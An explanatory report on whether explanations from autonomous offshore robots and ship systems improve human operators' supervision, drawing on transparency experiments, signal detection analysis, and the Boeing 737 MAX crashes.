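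## Whether explanations improve supervision

Showing operators a robot's reasons takes development work and some of their attention, so a company needs to know whether the explanations improve supervision. Good supervision means stopping the robot's bad actions in time and letting its good ones proceed promptly, at a workload an operator can sustain for a whole shift.

An explanation that people like, or that makes them trust the robot more or feel better informed, does not necessarily improve supervision. Participants in the 2018 and 2023 wording studies did not have to decide whether to stop a robot. The CSIRO tunnel study measured interventions but gave participants no reasons for robot behaviour.

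### One hundred proposals

Suppose an AUV's software proposes 100 changes of plan over a season. Ten are bad, meaning an engineer who knew all the facts would have stopped them. The table gives invented results for an operator with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals stopped | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Good proposals stopped | 18 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
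| Interruptions | 24 | 7 |
| Bad proposals missed | 4 | 7 |
| Correct decisions | 78 of 100 | 89 of 100 |

The AUV now carries out seven bad changes of plan instead of four. A company could easily still count the result as a success, because interruptions fall by about 70%, correct decisions rise from 78 to 89, and the operator may well trust the vehicle more. The extra bad changes don't show up in the accuracy figure because most proposals are good, so an operator who approved everything without looking would be right 90% of the time.

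Whether the explanations are worth having depends on what each kind of error costs. If a needless stop costs 1 unit and a missed bad proposal costs $k$, the total is $18 + 4k$ without explanations and $4 + 7k$ with them. The two are equal when

$$k = \frac{18 - 4}{7 - 4} \approx 4.7$$

The explanations save money if a miss costs less than 4.7 needless stops. That is probably true for a platform robot whose worst mistake is a blurred photograph of a gauge, but a miss costs far more for an AUV that might flood or get caught in a structure, so there the explanations do harm.

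Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people tell good from bad from how readily they agree. The first of these is

$$d' = z(\text{share of bad proposals stopped}) - z(\text{share of good proposals stopped})$$

where $z$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. Without explanations, $d'$ is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. With them, it is −0.52 + 1.70, or about 1.2. The operator has hardly become better at recognising a bad proposal and has mostly become readier to say yes.

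The table also leaves out timing. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) lists three ways a remote operator can get a takeover wrong: taking control needlessly, failing to take it when necessary, and taking it at the wrong time. A stop that comes after the AUV has hit a cable counts as a miss.

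Experimenters can count these errors only if they know which proposals are bad, and in the ferry-route study by Jose and colleagues they did not know.

### Trust ratings and behaviour

Much of the maritime research has asked people for their opinions instead. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated vessels, published between 2015 and March 2025. They report that most measure trust with rating-scale questionnaires, and they repeat an earlier complaint that most guidelines for improving trust and transparency come from experience rather than experiments.

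*Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* is a typical study. Navigators worked through scenarios with a system that suggested routes, then said how trustworthy and interpretable they found it and how it could be improved. Their answers are useful to designers but can't show whether the navigators would have caught a dangerous route.

People's stated trust in a system only loosely predicts whether they follow its advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 psychology students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions while a program called Caskade advised them. The correlation between how much students said they trusted Caskade and how often they followed it was 0.45, so differences in stated trust accounted for only about a fifth (0.45² ≈ 0.20) of the variation in behaviour.

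The same paper cites a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, who found no significant correlation across studies between individuals' trust in automation and their dependence on it. Changing the automation's reliability affected trust more than twice as much as it affected dependence. An operator who has seen an AUV make two mistakes might therefore report much less trust in it but still approve nearly as many of its proposals.

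Understanding is closer than trust to what supervision needs, and according to Zhang and colleagues, explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust. But an operator can understand a plan and still not notice a flaw in it.

### Experiments with ship navigators

The best evidence on understanding comes from *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 34 navigators interpreted the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

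More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness, increased workload and made people take longer to understand the display. But even in heavy traffic, when an operator most needs to understand the system's reasoning, navigators with a more transparent display still understood it well.

Navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its reasoning. The researchers warn developers to be careful about using such displays when time is short. An operator with ten minutes to judge a new survey plan has time for the explanation, but one watching a USV approach a fishing boat may not.

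The navigators' job was to interpret the system, so the experiment is strong evidence that transparency helps people understand it, but only indirect evidence that they would stop the manoeuvres that should be stopped. Madsen and colleagues give some reason to doubt that better understanding leads to better intervention. They measured awareness with a standard technique, interrupting the simulation to ask people what was going on. Extra layers of information did not improve awareness evenly across perception, comprehension and projection, and the researchers noticed the drift towards passive decisions mentioned earlier. Passivity is fine while the system is right, but if it grows because the display looks reassuring, it produces the pattern in the right-hand column of the table.

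### Choosing between uncrewed vehicles

Experiments on managing several uncrewed vehicles come closer to testing supervision because the software agent's advice is sometimes wrong and the researchers know when. An early example, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), put people in charge of a mixed group of vehicles and varied how much the agent revealed about itself. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, people used the agent more accurately when it revealed more, without increasing decision time or workload.

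Mercado and colleagues also found higher trust, but this finding is less solid because it held only for particular blocks of the data, as Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020). They reviewed this experiment and others on the three-level Situation Awareness-based Transparency framework. Performance sometimes improved with each level, as the framework predicts, but not always. Effects on workload were mostly weak. Designers had also put different information at the same level, which makes it hard to say what the experiments tested. Skraaning and colleagues thought it was too early to call the framework validated.

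Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment on confidence labels also shows where the gain in accuracy comes from. In each of 200 missions, students had up to 25 seconds to accept the program's choice of vehicle or pick the other one. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use, and how easily outsiders could spot the vehicle.

In half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the program gave these three qualities. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle the program rated higher on each, and a chart of how it had adjusted the scores for conditions such as rain. If the program failed to account for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the chart, so a student could catch the mistake by comparing the two.

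With the fuller display, students decided faster, reported less workload, rated trust and usability higher, and had a higher $d'$. The gain in $d'$ came from accepting correct advice, not from rejecting wrong advice, even though the display showed the evidence against it.

If the rates for students without confidence labels applied to the AUV's 100 proposals, needless stops would fall from about 14 to 8, and about three bad proposals would be missed either way. That is a real benefit and a better result than in the invented example. A company could reasonably hope for a similar drop in needless aborts, but not for fewer lost vehicles.

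However, Tatasciore and colleagues cite 2021 work by Bhaskara and others in which more transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling right advice from wrong.

Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and others that is more favourable overall. It covered both normal operation and automation failures, and found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Transparency also raised situation awareness and dependence on the automation. These averages combine very different kinds of transparency, such as raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how a program works. Accuracy can also rise while misses stay the same or increase, so a large average benefit does not show whether operators catch more bad decisions.

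### Licensed nuclear crews

Students may behave differently from professional operators. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room.

The first two experiments made local automation more visible, including interlocks, which block unsafe combinations of actions, and the controllers and protection systems attached to individual components. Crews performed better when they could see what these devices were doing. In the third experiment, the automation carried out operating procedures itself and reported on its work in its own displays, but the benefit did not appear again.

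An inspection robot's software has more in common with the automation in the third experiment. Both carry out connected steps, as when an AUV drops two survey lines, changes its route and surfaces early, whereas a protection system does one thing for one reason, such as closing a valve because the pressure is too high. Following a series of steps may take more attention than a status display can save. The researchers advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent.

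Tatasciore and colleagues are more optimistic. They write that realistic studies with experts have generally found better performance with transparency, and they cite studies of drivers, soldiers, navigators and these same nuclear crews. However, only the first two of the three nuclear experiments support that conclusion.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) also tested the "lumberjack" model with licensed crews. According to this model, the more work automation takes over, the better people perform in routine conditions and the worse they perform when it fails. They considered the support for it weak in complex work. In a reply to a critic, they say that human factors models have been of little use in predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies. If they are right, a developer can't infer from an experiment with students how a control-room crew will respond to a new display,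 and would have to test that display with the people who will use it.

### When explanations persuade

An explanation often comes from the same data as the decision, so it can be faithful and still make a bad decision look sound. If an AUV drops two survey lines because a faulty gauge puts the battery at 22%, the explanation "battery 22%" correctly states why it dropped them. To catch the error, the operator needs independent evidence, such as how much energy the vehicle has used since launch. Showing that figure beside the explanation encourages the operator to compare the two, while showing the explanation alone mostly gives the operator a reason to agree.

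Independent evidence isn't enough, though, because people also need a reason to look at it. The students in the vehicle experiment could compare the chart with the map and still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, told participants before each block of missions how reliable the program would be. In the less reliable blocks, a fuller display helped people reject more of the wrong advice and less of the good advice. In the highly reliable blocks, it did not reduce their acceptance of wrong advice. The researchers suspected that people had stopped examining the display closely.

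Explanations seem to help people catch errors mainly when they already expect some. This is a problem for offshore work, because a robot that a company trusts on its own will usually be highly reliable, so its operators may expect few errors.

Skipping checks can also be sensible. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, note that operators may deliberately check less advice to keep their workload manageable. If a thorough check takes a minute, an operator spends four minutes checking for each bad proposal when one in four is bad, but nearly 17 hours when one in 1,000 is bad. Telling operators to check everything is therefore unlikely to work for long. It would be more realistic to require a thorough check only for decisions that could lose the vehicle, damage a structure or hurt someone, and to accept that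 operators will approve most of the others without one.

Loft and colleagues' experiment measured how often people verified the advice, as well as whether they decided correctly. Offshore trials could also measure verification by recording whether control-room operators open the sensor readings before approving a plan. Researchers could then see if operators were skipping the readings, even if no bad plan had come up.

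### Remedies that researchers have tried

The simplest remedy is to tell people in advance what the software takes into account. In the collision experiment with Caskade, the usual rule was to turn right and pass behind the other ship, but sometimes a left turn was safer. In an earlier version, Caskade did not use the rule, and students followed its correct advice to turn left only 48% of the time. Pharmer and colleagues then built the rule into Caskade and told students so. Students followed correct left-turn advice more often, 61% of the time, and wrong advice less often, 68% of the time compared with 85% before.

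A company should want a change that improves both figures, and adding a few sentences to a training course costs little. But the comparison is between two separate experiments, in which the program differed as well as the instructions. Each student also saw only four pieces of wrong advice.

In their second experiment, half of the 56 students saw a confidence percentage beside each piece of advice. The table shows how accurate these percentages were for advice to turn, and how often the two groups together followed that advice.

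| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Advice was right | Students followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The percentages made no significant difference. Students who saw them followed wrong advice 61% of the time, compared with 51% for those who didn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The percentages may not have helped because they covered a narrow range and understated how good the advice was in easy cases, or because students could already see which encounters were difficult.

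Students who followed wrong advice passed much farther from the other ship than students who rejected it, at roughly 57 pixels compared with 21. This is hard to reconcile with the advice being wrong, so these figures should be read with some caution.

This result and the vehicle experiment, in which confidence labels changed how readily people agreed but didn't make them more accurate, suggest that confidence figures are a weak remedy. They might help busy operators more. Tatasciore and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people had a second task to do, and graded warnings, such as "potentially too high" between "ok" and "too high", worked better than simple alarms. With less time to check for themselves, people may have relied more on the grading. An operator with three vehicles is closer to that situation than a student with one ship is.

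Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people who could set the automation's level of transparency themselves were no more accurate than people with a fixed level. Operators may still prefer having the choice, but a company shouldn't expect it to prevent errors.

Researchers increasingly propose that the software should adjust the display instead. In *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues analysed 14 empirical papers and found a shift from always showing as much information as possible towards adapting it to the person and the situation. Zhang and colleagues propose a version for ships that would estimate the operator's workload from signs such as slow responses and adjust the amount of detail to match. This could help an operator in heavy traffic,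 but it could also choose the wrong amount at a bad moment, because slow responses might mean the operator is overloaded and needs less detail, or is puzzled and needs more. Any such system should not alter alarms or the readings behind them.

### Long shifts and rare mistakes

Laboratory experiments differ from offshore work most in how often something goes wrong. The student experiments lasted between 45 minutes and two hours, and between an eighth and a quarter of the advice to act was wrong. In the vehicle experiment, students also learned after each mission whether the program had been right. Offshore operators have less opportunity to learn when to disagree, because they might watch a robot for weeks without seeing a bad decision and might never find out that an abort was needless.

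Zhang and colleagues note that long monitoring can bore operators, and that people ashore lose "ship sense", the feel for a vessel that comes from its motion and the view outside. They also describe a proposal for one operator to supervise up to six ships in quiet waters, spending about ten minutes per hour on each, but they think current displays are barely adequate for monitoring even one.

Under that schedule, each ship goes unwatched for 50 minutes in every hour. If a ship made a bad decision at a random moment and no alert sounded, an average of about 21 minutes would pass before the operator looked. A survey vessel moving at 4 knots would travel about 1.4 nautical miles in that time. An explanation can't help until someone reads it, so for fleets the alert may matter more than the explanation's wording.

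Simulator findings about understanding probably carry over fairly well to offshore work, because what a person can work out from a display in a few minutes depends mostly on the display and their training. Simulator studies probably overstate how well people would catch errors offshore. People in an experiment expect something to happen, and the results with highly reliable advice suggest that they check less once they stop expecting it.

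Field data could correct for this, but they are hard to collect. If the share of bad proposals that operators stop fell from 60% without explanations to 30% with them, a study would need about 42 bad proposals in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one proposal in 1,000 is bad, the study would have to cover about 84,000 proposals, or 4,200 shifts at 20 proposals per shift.

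A cheaper way would be to mix fake bad proposals into ordinary work, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. The operator would see a plausible but flawed change of plan, and the software would withdraw it after they accepted or rejected it. This would also give operators practice in disagreeing. A company would have to keep the test proposals few and harmless, so that nobody rejected a real proposal thinking it was a test.

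The field records from land-based search missions and the Perseverance rover show that experts can supervise capable robots, but neither includes a comparison of supervision with and without explanations.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The clearest accident evidence comes from aviation. Skraaning and colleagues analyse the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In both crashes, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

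Part of the problem has been traced to two opposite meanings of transparency. In human factors research, automation is transparent if people can see into it. In some other branches of engineering, it is transparent if it works so smoothly that people never notice it. MCAS, the flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, followed the second idea. Emails between its developers and the regulator showed that this was deliberate.

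The 737 MAX crashes are strong evidence against hiding automation that can take control of a vehicle, since pilots can hardly diagnose a function they don't know exists. They are weaker evidence about the choice facing offshore companies, whose operators generally know the autonomy software is there. An on-screen message that MCAS was lowering the nose because the angle of attack was too high would have told the pilots what was acting on the aircraft, and they might have switched it off. But the message would also have repeated the false sensor reading as the reason, so the pilots would still have needed the reading from the aircraft's second sensor, which disagreed.
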